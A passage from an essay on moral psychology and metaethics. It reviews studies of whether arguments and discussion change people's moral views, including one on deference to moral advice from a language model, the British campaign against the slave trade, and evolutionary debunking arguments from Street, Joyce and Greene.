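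The two results conflict less than they seem to, because ethicists differ from the students. Ethicists, unlike the students, were not assigned at random, so we don't know how they would have behaved in another profession. They also read good arguments on both sides of many questions, which may push different people in different directions and leave the average unchanged. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose meat because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less meat from factory farms.

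The effects of a class may also wear off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 economics students at Occidental College, some of whom had a session of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. The share of these students' campus lunches and dinners that contained meat fell from about 58% to about 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its original level by the end of the year. The session gave different reasons from Rachels's, some of them about the students' own health. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and his co-authors from following their own students for longer. If the effect on what those students ate also faded, they would end up like the philosophy professors, disapproving of meat but eating it anyway.

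### A term of moral philosophy

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 199 Princeton University students at the start and end of a term. Of these, 137 were taking an introduction to moral philosophy. The students judged controversial practices, such as the death penalty, euthanasia and having more than two children, on a seven-point scale. They also rated their confidence in each judgment and how much they had based it on deliberation and on intuition.

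Over the term, the philosophy students' views moved by about a quarter of a point more than the other students', and they were more likely to switch sides on an issue. Their views changed a great deal on eating meat but hardly at all on abortion. Views also didn't change on seat-belt laws and compulsory vaccination, which the researchers had asked about but the course ran out of time to cover. This makes it more likely that the teaching caused the changes, and not just a term at university.

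The philosophy students also said that they now deliberated more, relied less on intuition and felt more confident. Only relying less on intuition was associated with changing their views. Students who said they deliberated more also became more confident. Views changed most among students who had relied heavily on intuition at the start and very little at the end.

Neither side predicted all of these results. If students had weighed the arguments and followed the better ones, those who deliberated more should have changed their views more. Haidt would expect the largest changes among students whose intuitions were weak to begin with. Some students thought harder and became more sure of themselves, which Mercier and Sperber expect when people think about an opinion they already have. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments can change moral views by giving people reasons to doubt their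 intuitions. This resembles Alexander's view that reasoning lets people set aside an intuition they still have.

The evidence for this suggestion is much weaker than the evidence that the course changed students' views. A student whose reliance on intuition fell by one point changed her view by only about 0.04 of a point more than one whose reliance stayed the same. The evidence also depends on students knowing what their judgments were based on, and people are unreliable about this, since they will defend answers they never gave. A student may say that she no longer relies on intuition because she has just given up the answer that felt right, in which case her doubt about intuition would be a result of changing her mind, not the cause.

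The researchers tested more directly whether doubting intuitions changes people's moral views. Half of the philosophy students spent part of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuitions can bias people. This exercise made almost no further difference to their views, but there may have been too few students to detect an effect.

Social pressure doesn't explain the results well. The lecturer kept his views to himself and disagreed with some of the changes in students' views. On eating meat and spending on luxuries, where views changed most, students largely agreed at the start of the term and were divided by the end, so they weren't all copying one another.

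### Advice with absurd reasons

In a classroom, the reasons come with a teacher, classmates and an hour of attention. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, separated some of these influences by using advice from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Participants considered everyday dilemmas in which they could do what suited them or help someone else. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

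In the first of three studies, some people believed the advice came from a human philosopher and others believed it came from the program. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but both groups changed their answers to the same extent. In the second study, people first used a program that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of this earlier advice did not affect how much the program's later advice persuaded them.

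In the third study, the program gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, and absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the program one answer at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. This worries the researchers because they think people should come to hold a moral belief by seeing why it is true.

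At first sight, this is the result in this section that counts most against both the rationalists and Mercier and Sperber. Sarah would probably have ignored Martin's advice about the subway if he hadn't given a reason, but here people followed the recommendation just as readily without one. This is less of a problem for Haidt, who never thought the quality of an argument mattered much. But he does expect people to be swayed by those they like and admire, and the advice was just as persuasive when it came from an adviser they trusted less.

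The dilemmas may explain much of this. For example, one of the everyday moral questions that Landes and colleagues describe is whether to go out of your way to pick up litter in a park. A person who reads that she should pick it up doesn't need to be told why. If the recommendation was enough to remind people of the good reasons, spelling them out would add nothing. The puzzle about Linda was different, because the argument contained something that most people had missed. A better test of whether reasons matter would use moral questions where most people haven't thought of the best argument.

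Mercier and Sperber's view can also explain why absurd reasons may make a recommendation less persuasive. Like Ana's failure to find a good argument in the calculation about Ben, a nonsensical defence is evidence against the recommendation. If absurd reasons do have this effect, people were reading the reasons and could recognise bad ones, even though good ones didn't help.

### Appealing to the listener's values

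Haidt and his colleagues also developed moral foundations theory, which says that people's moral intuitions are of several basic kinds, including care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and purity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. So an argument should work best if it appeals to something the listener already cares about.

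Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether moral arguments persuade people in a study of 375 Americans. Participants reported their values and political views, and took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read short arguments, some appealing to care and fairness and others to loyalty, authority and reverence for tradition. Arguments from care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while the others persuaded only conservatives. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, a person's values mattered more than their political affiliation, so participants weren't just siding with arguments that sounded like their own party's.

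Haidt predicted this pattern, but Mercier and Sperber or a rationalist could have as well. Mercier and Sperber say that an argument has to start from premises the listener accepts, and "this would be disloyal" is a poor premise for someone who doesn't care about loyalty. A rationalist can say that a person who values fairness has good reason to change her mind when she learns a policy is unfair. The three accounts differ on whether the listener is seeing a reason or having a feeling, which this experiment didn't test.

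People can try to persuade their political opponents by arguing for their own position from the opponents' values, which psychologists call moral reframing. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, review the evidence on whether it works. In one experiment, messages that described pollution as contamination made conservatives' attitudes to the environment match those of liberals. In another, conversations that appealed to each person's own values increased support for abortion. Most of the studies they review found that reframing helped, but at least five found that it didn't, or that it worked only in some cases.

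How rarely people appeal to their opponents' values matters more for the question of what moral reasoning is for. In two studies by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, people wrote messages to persuade their political opponents, and fewer than 10% of them appealed to the opponents' values. If people evolved to reason in order to persuade, it is odd that they overlook such an obvious way to do it. Mercier and Sperber can answer that speakers are lazy and rely on listeners to tell them what is wrong with their arguments, and in these studies no listener could reply.

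Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla showed 249 American liberals two finished messages in favour of protecting the environment, one based on liberal values and one on conservative values, and asked which they would use on a conservative audience. Most (73%) chose the conservative message, because they thought it would work better. The others tended to say that they wanted to be true to their own beliefs. Laziness doesn't explain their choice, because both messages were already written. Both groups generally felt that the liberal message had more integrity. For some people, then, giving moral reasons seems to be partly a matter of saying what they believe, even when something else would persuade better.

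### Persuaded but less willing to compromise

Moral arguments can also make the people they persuade harder to deal with. We saw that people who use moral arguments tend to end up with more extreme views. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, found something similar in people who read them. In three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, participants read about a new technology, either a crime surveillance system or software that helps companies choose whom to hire. Some read moral objections to it, such as that it was unfair or harmful. Others read practical objections, such as that it was expensive and inefficient. A third group read only a neutral description.

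Both kinds of objection turned people against the technology. People who had read the moral objections were more likely to say that their opinion was connected to their basic beliefs about right and wrong, while people who had read the practical ones became less likely to say so. In the third experiment, the researchers also measured willingness to compromise, for example by asking people whether they would work with a manager who disagreed with them, and by having them play a game for money. Those who had read the moral objections were less willing to compromise.

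Haidt would expect this, since he thinks moral arguments persuade by triggering feelings. The researchers found signs that anger and disgust caused the change. Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't predict any difference between moral and practical arguments, as long as both are good. Rationalists can explain the difference without calling it a failure of reasoning. Someone who learns that a hiring program costs too much may reasonably accept it at a lower price, but if she learns that it rejects people because of their race, a lower price gives her no reason to accept it.

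## Does argument between people improve moral views?

Good arguments sometimes change people's moral views, but the new views may be no better. Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to improve moral views when the people who disagree mainly want to get things right. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, they admit that this is hard to test. Researchers knew the answers to the four-card problem and the Linda puzzle, so they could count how many people in the groups found them, but there is no agreed answer about Tom. If a moral question had a clear benchmark, people would have no reason to argue about it.

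Experiments on sacrificial dilemmas run into this problem. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 52.9% of judgments were utilitarian (in favour of the greater number) when people answered by intuition, 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after they talked in a group. According to *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, 21.5% of adults chose to act in the trolley dilemma when alone and then agreed with their group not to, compared with 6.4% of adolescents. A utilitarian would conclude that talking made these people's views worse, especially the adults', while someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would conclude the opposite.

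### Substitutes for an answer sheet

Researchers have used four substitutes for the missing answer, and each can mislead them.

Researchers studying children can check whether a child moves towards what adults agree on. This test works for simple questions, but in most slave-owning societies adults agreed that slavery was acceptable, and a child who came to share that view hadn't improved.

Researchers can check whether adults know more after a discussion. Ana would judge Tom better if she learned that Mira had asked him to present the work as his own. But she and Ben could learn every fact about the proposal and still disagree about what Tom owed Mira.

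Researchers can also check whether people's views move closer together, but this may happen because the arguments are good or because people want to fit in. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* uses "moral alignment" for cases where people adjust their moral beliefs to what they take to be their group's norms, and notes that people tend to move towards what they think most others believe. Agreement therefore doesn't show that a view is right, since the guild members who saw nothing wrong with a master taking all the credit also agreed with each other.

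Historians and philosophers mostly pick a change that nearly everyone now approves of, such as the end of slavery, and ask what caused it. A society that had changed for the worse might also approve of the change, so some philosophers prefer to ask whether the process of change was good. Hanno Sauer replies in *Trust the Process* (2025) that identifying cases of moral progress is not inherently objectionable. He is surely right about slavery. But looking back is useful only for questions that people have settled, and it draws attention to the arguments that won.

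### Two boys and some broken cups

The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about two boys. John's mother calls him to dinner, and as he opens the dining-room door he knocks over a tray he couldn't have known was there, breaking six cups. David climbs on a chair to get sweets while his mother is out, and he breaks one cup. Some children say John is naughtier because he broke more cups, while adults say David is.

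Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen paired nine- and ten-year-olds who had given different answers and asked each pair to agree on one. According to Mercier and Sperber, the pairs were five times more likely to settle on David than on John.

Leman (1998) reports that pairs of children usually settled on the adult answer whether a boy or a girl argued for it, but the time they took varied. Two boys or two girls agreed in about 42 seconds. A girl took 89 seconds to persuade a boy, while a boy took only 30 to persuade a girl. So the children were partly responding to who was speaking, as Haidt would expect, though the speaker's sex seldom decided the outcome. The slowest pairs also discussed the reasons most thoroughly, because the boys resisted and the girls had to explain.

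The adult answer also had some advantages that have nothing to do with argument. Leman and Duveen's *Gender identity, social influence and children's conversations* describes an experiment with 191 children in the East End of London, 120 of whom later talked in pairs. Mercier and Sperber write that most nine-year-olds begin by choosing John, but here 111 chose David on their own and only 65 chose John. Many children this age are moving towards the adult answer anyway, so discussion may only speed up the change. Leman and Duveen also cite an earlier finding that fits Mercier and Sperber's view well. Children at this stage seemed to find the more advanced arguments compelling in themselves, and accepted the less advanced ones only when the other child argued very hard.

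Piaget saw no reason to rank judging by intentions above judging by damage before he looked at how children develop. He inferred that judging by intentions was more adequate from the fact that children come to it as they get older. Most of us would say an accident isn't naughty, whatever the age of the person judging it, so judging by intentions seems a safe standard here, but it won't help with questions on which adults disagree.

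### Adults talking for a few minutes

In 2017 Mercier and three colleagues published three studies of adults. In the first, arguments changed people's minds even about some emotionally charged moral questions. The second and third tested discussion and found no consistent effect on moral judgments. This is disappointing for Mercier, whose theory says that reasoning works best in discussion. Discussion may have had less effect because people had to think of their own arguments, whereas researchers can choose a strong one to print. Discussion may also have pushed people in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged.

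Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied two live crowds of 3,288 and 582 people. Each person heard four stories, each about a controversial action, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how sure they were. Groups of three then had two minutes per story to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. Afterwards everyone rated the actions again individually.

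Between 34% and 56% of people, depending on the story, had started at 0 or 10. Groups agreed less often when their members started further apart. For the same distance, they agreed more often when one person was about halfway between the other two than when two people stood together against one. Groups also agreed more often when the person in the middle was confident. Most people with middling views weren't, but 29% of those who had answered 5 put their confidence at 8 or more. The researchers call such people "confident grays", and they had more influence on the group's rating than either of the other two members.

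In groups that reached agreement, the person at one end also moved towards the person at the other end when they rated the action again on their own. So people can be influenced by somebody who strongly disagrees with them, even in two minutes. It is harder to say whether reasons influenced them, because the ratings would look much the same whether the person in the middle explained each side to the other or just proposed a number that both could accept. A view also isn't better because it is in the middle. In the 1780s, someone halfway between the slave traders and the abolitionists might have wanted to continue the slave trade with less crowded ships.

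Discussion can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Researchers surveyed people on ethical questions before and after they talked with their peers, and found that the discussion seemed to raise people's confidence in their moral beliefs. It also raised their confidence in factual beliefs, including wrong ones. The researchers consider this evidence preliminary, but it is a good reason not to trust a group's feeling that it has made progress.

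### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Psychologists have often found that discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured, which they call group polarization. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, for example, measured how far each person moved towards the nearer end of an eight-point scale after discussing moral dilemmas in a group. It compared groups whose members all started on the same side with groups whose members didn't.

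People who become more extreme together aren't always making a mistake. Suppose three colleagues have no idea whether Tom habitually takes credit for other people's work. Then each sees him do it on a different occasion and comes to think there is a 70% chance that it is a habit. If they compare notes, the odds should be (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so each should now be about 93% sure. But if all three heard about the same occasion from Ana, they have no new evidence to give each other and should stay at 70%. They may take each other's agreement as confirmation and go up to 93% anyway.

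Mercier and Sperber's theory makes such mistakes likely in like-minded groups, since everyone looks for arguments on the same side and nobody has a reason to object. It implies that groups whose members disagree should do better, but the evidence from Navajas and colleagues is mixed. The average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of their discussions and less extreme in 42.5%, although the moves towards the middle were larger. Groups that reached a consensus were more likely to become moderate, unless their members' initial ratings were lopsided. For example, if three members start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3 but the middle rating is 9, so the group becomes more extreme if the others follow the member at 9.

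Deliberative polls are a longer and more careful kind of discussion. The political scientists Robert Luskin and James Fishkin have organised them in dozens of cities. They bring together a sample of citizens to discuss a public policy in small groups, with a moderator guiding them. According to *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, a study of group decisions about soil removed in Fukushima, people who consider diverse perspectives in these polls often become more moderate on average.

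One poll took place in Omagh, a town in Northern Ireland where a bomb planted by an IRA splinter group killed 29 people in 1998. Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues asked a sample of local Catholics and Protestants to discuss education policy, including schools that would teach children of both religions together. The participants changed their minds on several points without splitting into hostile camps, and they knew much more about education policy at the end. They also found each other more trustworthy and more open to reason than they had expected.

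The Omagh participants became better informed, and for people in their position, learning to trust each other may matter more than agreeing about schools. But they could also learn from a moderator and an organised event, so we can't credit the improvement to argument alone. Critics also say that what works for a few people in a room won't work for millions. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday on which citizens would meet to discuss the coming election.

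Bringing together people who disagree isn't enough if their opinions mark which side they are on. Mercier and Sperber expect arguments to do better on questions such as how the police should deal with crime in a neighbourhood, where people's answers don't mark them as friends or enemies. Kumar and May add that people need to trust and respect each other. Their example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, whose members picket soldiers' funerals with hateful signs. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She says she wouldn't have listened to them if they hadn't been friendly, and might never have changed her mind without their arguments. Haidt would stress the friendship, and this is only one person's account of why she changed. Still, her new friends held views that her church had taught her to hate,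 so affection alone doesn't explain why she befriended them.

### The British campaign against the slave trade

Mercier and Sperber's main historical case, Britain's abolition of the slave trade, is about whether arguments can change a whole country. At the end of the eighteenth century the British dominated the transatlantic trade and had just acquired large territories in the Americas that slaves could have worked, yet Parliament abolished the trade in 1807.

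The abolitionists accused the British of inconsistency for taking pride in being Christian and free while being the world's leading slave traders. This is an example of the consistency reasoning that Campbell and Kumar describe. James Dore made this argument in a 1788 sermon, and the historian Seymour Drescher considers the contradiction the main force behind popular support for abolition.

The slavers answered that life in Africa was unbearable, that slaves enjoyed music and tobacco on the ships, and that nine out of ten were glad to be captured. Few people in Britain knew enough to contradict them. The slavers also said that abolition would ruin whole cities and cost seventy million pounds, a number they seem to have made up.

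The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling around England to collect evidence about the slave trade. His work led to the *Abstract of the Evidence*, which became the campaign's most important document. Former slavers testified to what they had seen, and freed slaves wrote popular accounts of their lives. In Parliament, William Wilberforce argued from his opponents' own premises. They claimed that no merchant would mistreat such valuable cargo, and he answered that merchants made more money by crowding the slaves and cutting their food. They relied on Edward Long's *History of Jamaica*, which said that slaves had the most children when they worked least. Wilberforce concluded that if planters were less brutal, they wouldn't need to import more slaves.

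In 1792 three quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually. The House of Lords delayed, and then fear of the French Revolution and Napoleon stalled all radical causes for years.

Other historians give arguments little role in explaining abolition. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against the slave trade, and later against slavery, because the West Indian colonies were in economic decline and British industrialists no longer needed them. Drescher replied that the trade was still growing when Parliament ended it. Political explanations do better, particularly for the timing. In 1806 Parliament banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, and supporters presented this partly as a way to hurt France in the war. The philosopher Agnes Tam, whom Rehren and Blunden discuss, thinks that abolitionists succeeded because they gave Britons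 a new idea of what British honour required. If she is right, many people may have opposed the trade because they cared what sort of nation they belonged to, not because they had noticed a contradiction.

The Commons had accepted the moral case fifteen years before the trade ended, so the arguments better explain why many people wanted abolition than why it happened in 1807. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that the economy and international politics helped. We also can't separate the effect of Clarkson's reasons from that of the feelings they aroused, as with Rachels's argument about factory farms. But the quality of the evidence seems to have mattered. Both sides were biased, and the slavers' claims became harder to believe once witnesses had described the ships, as Mercier and Sperber would predict if listeners can tell good arguments from bad.

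### Predicting which moral views will spread

A single campaign can't show that arguments generally have this effect. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested moral argument theory, which covers many issues. The theory assumes, much as Jansson and Strimling found, that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. It predicts that the opinion people can best defend by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty, which the researchers say has an "argument advantage", will gradually spread.

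Their mathematical model divides people into "liberals" and "conservatives" by which arguments move them. When people hear an argument for a view they don't hold, conservatives switch with probability *s*, whichever view it is. Liberals also switch with probability *s* to the view with the argument advantage, but they abandon that view with probability only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage.

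Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group accept gay marriage, the position with the advantage. Everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person, *s* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.5. Of the 500 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 250 hear an argument for it and 50 switch. Of the 500 who accept it, 250 hear an argument against it, but only 25 switch. So 525 liberals now accept it. Among conservatives, 50 switch each way, so the number who accept it stays at 500. In the next round, slightly more than half of all arguments are in favour, because more people now accept gay marriage. About 51 conservatives switch to accepting it and about 49 switch away from it. Conservatives therefore follow liberals, but more slowly, even though they find neither side's arguments better.

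To measure the argument advantage, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well arguments supported each side of 33 moral issues. An opinion's advantage is the average score of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus their average score for the opposite opinion. The Greek and American answers were almost the same. The researchers then used surveys from 94 societies, some going back to the 1980s, to estimate how fast each opinion had gained or lost support.

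| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in the odds of holding it, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.2 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.7 |

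A society where 30% of people think homosexuality can be justified would, at this rate, reach about 45% in ten years. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so the advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in change between issues. Opinions that people could best defend by appealing to loyalty, authority and purity tended to lose support. Opinions also changed faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness.

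The researchers discuss one clear failure, the fall in support for immigrants' rights. They suggest that support fell because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the economic consequences. The table shows another failure, a small rise in acceptance of beating children in the 35 societies with data.

The larger problem is that the researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened, so some people may say that fairness supports gay marriage because they already accept it. The evidence for the theory would be stronger if someone had asked the same questions in 1980. Like Jansson and Strimling's experiment, the theory also doesn't settle whether listeners are recognizing a reason or having a feeling.

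The theory also does not imply that moral views are improving. People who think morality consists only of harm, fairness and liberty will see these trends as progress, but those who also value tradition and purity will see society neglecting much of what matters.

### Does reasoning drive moral progress?

In *A Better Ape* (2022), Kumar and Campbell argue that reasoning has driven moral progress, including the abolition of slavery, greater equality for women and the decline of homophobia. On their account, people first learn facts, such as that women do well in high-status jobs or that racism causes black people great harm. If their society lets them reason together, they then notice that they have been treating similar people differently, and some change their views. Kumar and Campbell think such progress lasts longer than progress that comes from fashion or copying influential people, because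 people understand the reasons for it.

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden argue that neither psychology nor history supports the idea that argument improves people's moral views. The psychological effects are small, and nobody knows how often people reason this way in daily life. The experiments also mostly use trolley cases, which may be weak evidence of how people come to treat women or strangers as equals.

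The historical evidence has gaps. Kumar and Campbell show that people had better access to facts, but people may not take in the facts available to them. The internet has put a huge amount of science within reach, yet the average person's knowledge of science has barely changed. Even if a society became better informed and more tolerant, the people who learned more may not be the ones who became more tolerant. Suppose 40 out of 100 townspeople read Clarkson's evidence and 40 come to oppose the slave trade. Reading may have changed the opponents' minds if they are the same 40 people, but not if they are 40 others who followed the vicar.

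Moral views may also change before the contact or argument that seems to explain the change. People who have contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but perhaps less prejudiced people seek out contact. Speakers may take up a moral cause only once it is winning. Something else, such as growing prosperity or pressure to conform, could also have made people both better informed and more tolerant. Finally, facts can change people through sympathy instead of reasoning. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more empathetic, and less through what they learn.

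Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. This seems right about the reasoning of millions of ordinary people, which nobody recorded. But their conclusion is too strong for abolition in one respect, because we know what Clarkson and Wilberforce argued before the vote of 1792. Rehren and Blunden also set aside the possibility that a few people reason their way to a better view and the rest adopt it through law, prestige or conformity. The abolition campaign may well have worked partly like that, and Haidt could accept this without changing his model.

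Some evidence suggests there has been less moral progress to explain. In *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, Jetter (2025) measured how often 15 million books from 1800 to 2000 used words expressing universal moral concern. Such words became markedly rarer in every language he examined, including English, French, Chinese and Russian. Counting words is a rough way to measure concern, though, since people may stop writing that all men are brothers once they take it for granted.

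According to *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, the moral arguments people cite look much like arguments that were known long before, which suggests that people use them to justify what they do. The abolitionists didn't invent most of their arguments, but they added evidence, and an old argument improves when somebody establishes the facts it depends on.

The philosopher Stefaan Blancke explains in *Objectify and Commit* (2025) how reasoning could lead to progress even if people reason mainly to persuade others and look good. People who want to convince others have to offer reasons that others can share. For example, a post about the paper (Blancke, 2025) describes someone who resents Covid restrictions. He won't win much support by saying so, but he may if he says he is defending freedom. Other opponents can then use the same reason, so it spreads. Giving a reason in public also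 commits a person to it. Someone who appeals to universal human rights to improve her own position will look like a hypocrite if she ignores the rights of other groups, so she has an incentive to respect them.

This would explain why the charge of inconsistency hurt the British, who had long boasted about their liberty. Blancke adds that people make their reasons only as objective as their audience demands, so the process needn't lead to better moral views. Jefferson had publicly committed himself to the equality of all men but kept his slaves. Most of the planters around him also owned slaves and were unlikely to hold him to that commitment.

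## Would a persuasive function count against moral truth?

If people make their reasons only as objective as their audience demands, as Blancke thinks, then an undemanding audience will accept almost anything. A reader of Haidt or of Mercier and Sperber might go further and conclude that moral reasoning gives us no grounds for believing anything about right and wrong. The argument would run as follows:

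1. Moral reasoning evolved mainly to win other people's agreement.
2. Whether a moral argument wins agreement doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true.
3. If people reach beliefs by using an ability that evolved for a purpose unconnected with truth, those beliefs are unjustified.
4. So the beliefs people reach by moral reasoning are unjustified.

Even if this debunking argument succeeds, the beliefs may be true. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), the philosopher Guy Kahane imagines members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they think him great only because somebody brainwashed them. They have lost their reason to think he is great at all, so they can't just go back to arguing about which of his qualities makes him great. He might still be great. In the same way, Tom may have wronged Mira even if Ana's reasoning gives her no grounds for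 thinking so.

Rationalists can deny the first premise. Some philosophers hold that people keep making moral assertions because doing so helps listeners understand morality, which would make the premise doubtful. *Thinking Functionally About Moral Assertion* (2025) objects that this account doesn't fit moral assertions made with emotional force.

Mercier and Sperber accept the first premise but deny the second, because they think demanding listeners make true conclusions easier to defend than false ones. Dogramaci calls the reasons they describe "advertised" reasons, meaning those that people present as good, whether or not they are. Such reasons are more likely to be good if the audience is well informed. Constructivists also deny the second premise, since they think that what people could agree on after proper argument is part of what makes a moral claim correct. Haidt comes closest to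 accepting both premises, but he has his own view of moral truth.

### Doubts about where moral reasoning starts

Most philosophers who discuss evolution and moral truth focus on a different argument, about what people value before they start to reason. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. She argues that people who thought they owed more to strangers, or that a kindness was a reason to harm the giver, would have left few descendants.

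Street thinks natural selection shaped our moral judgments indirectly, by giving us simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. Our judgments grew out of these tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees. If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called upon to kill children who weren't theirs, women wouldn't hold it against them for long, and our considered moral views would be very different.

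A realist, who thinks that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, has to explain how these evolved tendencies relate to those truths. If they are unrelated, then like a boat steered to Bermuda by wind and tides, we could arrive at the truth only by luck. The realist can instead say that ancestors who grasped moral truths did better than those who didn't. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons, much as giraffes evolved long necks. Street answers that it is simpler to suppose that ancestors who felt they should look after their children did so, and therefore had more descendants, whether or not they were right.

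Street concludes that realism is false but keeps moral truth in another form. The philosopher Richard Joyce drew a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). If you discovered that someone had slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, you should stop being sure that he lost until you found independent evidence. Joyce thinks that learning how our moral beliefs evolved should affect us in a similar way.

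Neither argument depends on what reasoning is for. Ana could reason without mistakes and still start from values that she has only because they helped her ancestors. The argument from persuasion could also succeed even if those two fail. Ana and Ben might be right that people should share credit but still reach the wrong verdict on Tom because Ana is the better talker.

The two arguments are connected by the suggestion that reasoning can correct for evolution's influence on our values. Street replies that people can assess a value judgment only by using other value judgments. If most of those are wrong too, reasoning from them is an unreliable way to correct the first.

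Reflection that makes our moral judgments consistent can improve fairly good judgments and make bad ones worse. Suppose Ana considers five cases that she should judge alike. She judges each independently, notices that her judgments conflict, and adopts the majority verdict for all five. If each first judgment has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With a 30% chance, that falls to about 16%. Street's argument requires that, if realism is true, our first judgments are mostly wrong. She infers this from the enormous number of possible values and the lack of any link between evolution and the truth. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, shows that such arguments rely on substantive claims about how moral judgments evolved, so new evidence could undermine them.

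### Greene's charge against Kant

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene accuses only deontology of rationalization. Deontologists such as Kant hold that some actions are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and usually explain this by appealing to rights and duties. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, hold that only consequences ultimately matter. The title comes from Nietzsche's joke that Kant wanted to prove, in a way that would baffle the common man, that the common man was right.

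Greene imagines a friend, Alice, who comes home from her dates praising one man's wit and complaining that another is self-absorbed. After several years you notice that she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. You can conclude that she is rationalizing even if you haven't examined any of her reasons. Greene thinks that emotional reactions predict deontological judgments much as height predicts Alice's. Kant argued that wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it does no good, and people find punishing satisfying. Some philosophers argue that we must save the drowning child in Singer's example but have no comparable duty to starving children abroad, and people feel more for a child in front of them. Evolution can explain these feelings. Our ancestors needed to deter cheats, and they had no dealings with people on other continents. It would be a strange coincidence if an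 abstract theory of rights and duties independently supported the same verdicts.

Greene's argument works only if the feelings respond to things that don't matter morally. In a comment published with Greene's essay, John Mikhail argues that people unconsciously classify actions much as a lawyer would, and notice whether a harm is a means to an end or a side effect. He tested two cases in which someone can save five people by diverting a train onto a side track. In one, the train slows down because it hits a man, and 48% of people thought it permissible to divert the train. In the other, it slows down because it hits a heavy object that the man is standing in front of, and 62% thought it permissible. Many philosophers think the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect matters morally.

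Greene admitted that his first account of what triggers the emotional reaction was wrong and that Mikhail had found a real effect. But he pointed out that a gap of 14 percentage points is small compared with the 60 to 80 points between the switch and footbridge cases. People are also more willing to drop the man through a trapdoor with a switch than to push him, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally. So our intuitions about these cases probably respond to a mixture of factors, and the coincidence Greene describes is more suspicious for some deontological judgments than for others.

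Consequentialists can't easily escape the charge either. Greene thinks they must reach their distinctive judgments by weighing costs and benefits, but later experiments have provided little evidence that reflection makes people more utilitarian. Utilitarians also usually start from the belief that suffering is bad, and few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution. Street points out that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have had few descendants. Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that philosophers can't use evolution against one set of moral views without facing a parallel argument against all of them.

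Greene partly concedes this. He allows that evolution may also explain why parents love their own children more than other people's, and he thinks that someone who refused to act on any evolved tendency would be "ultimately unwilling to be human". He doesn't try to settle in the essay which evolved tendencies to act on. Elsewhere he argues that consequentialist principles, though not true, are the best available standard for making public decisions and for judging which parts of human nature to change.

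### Using reason to doubt reason

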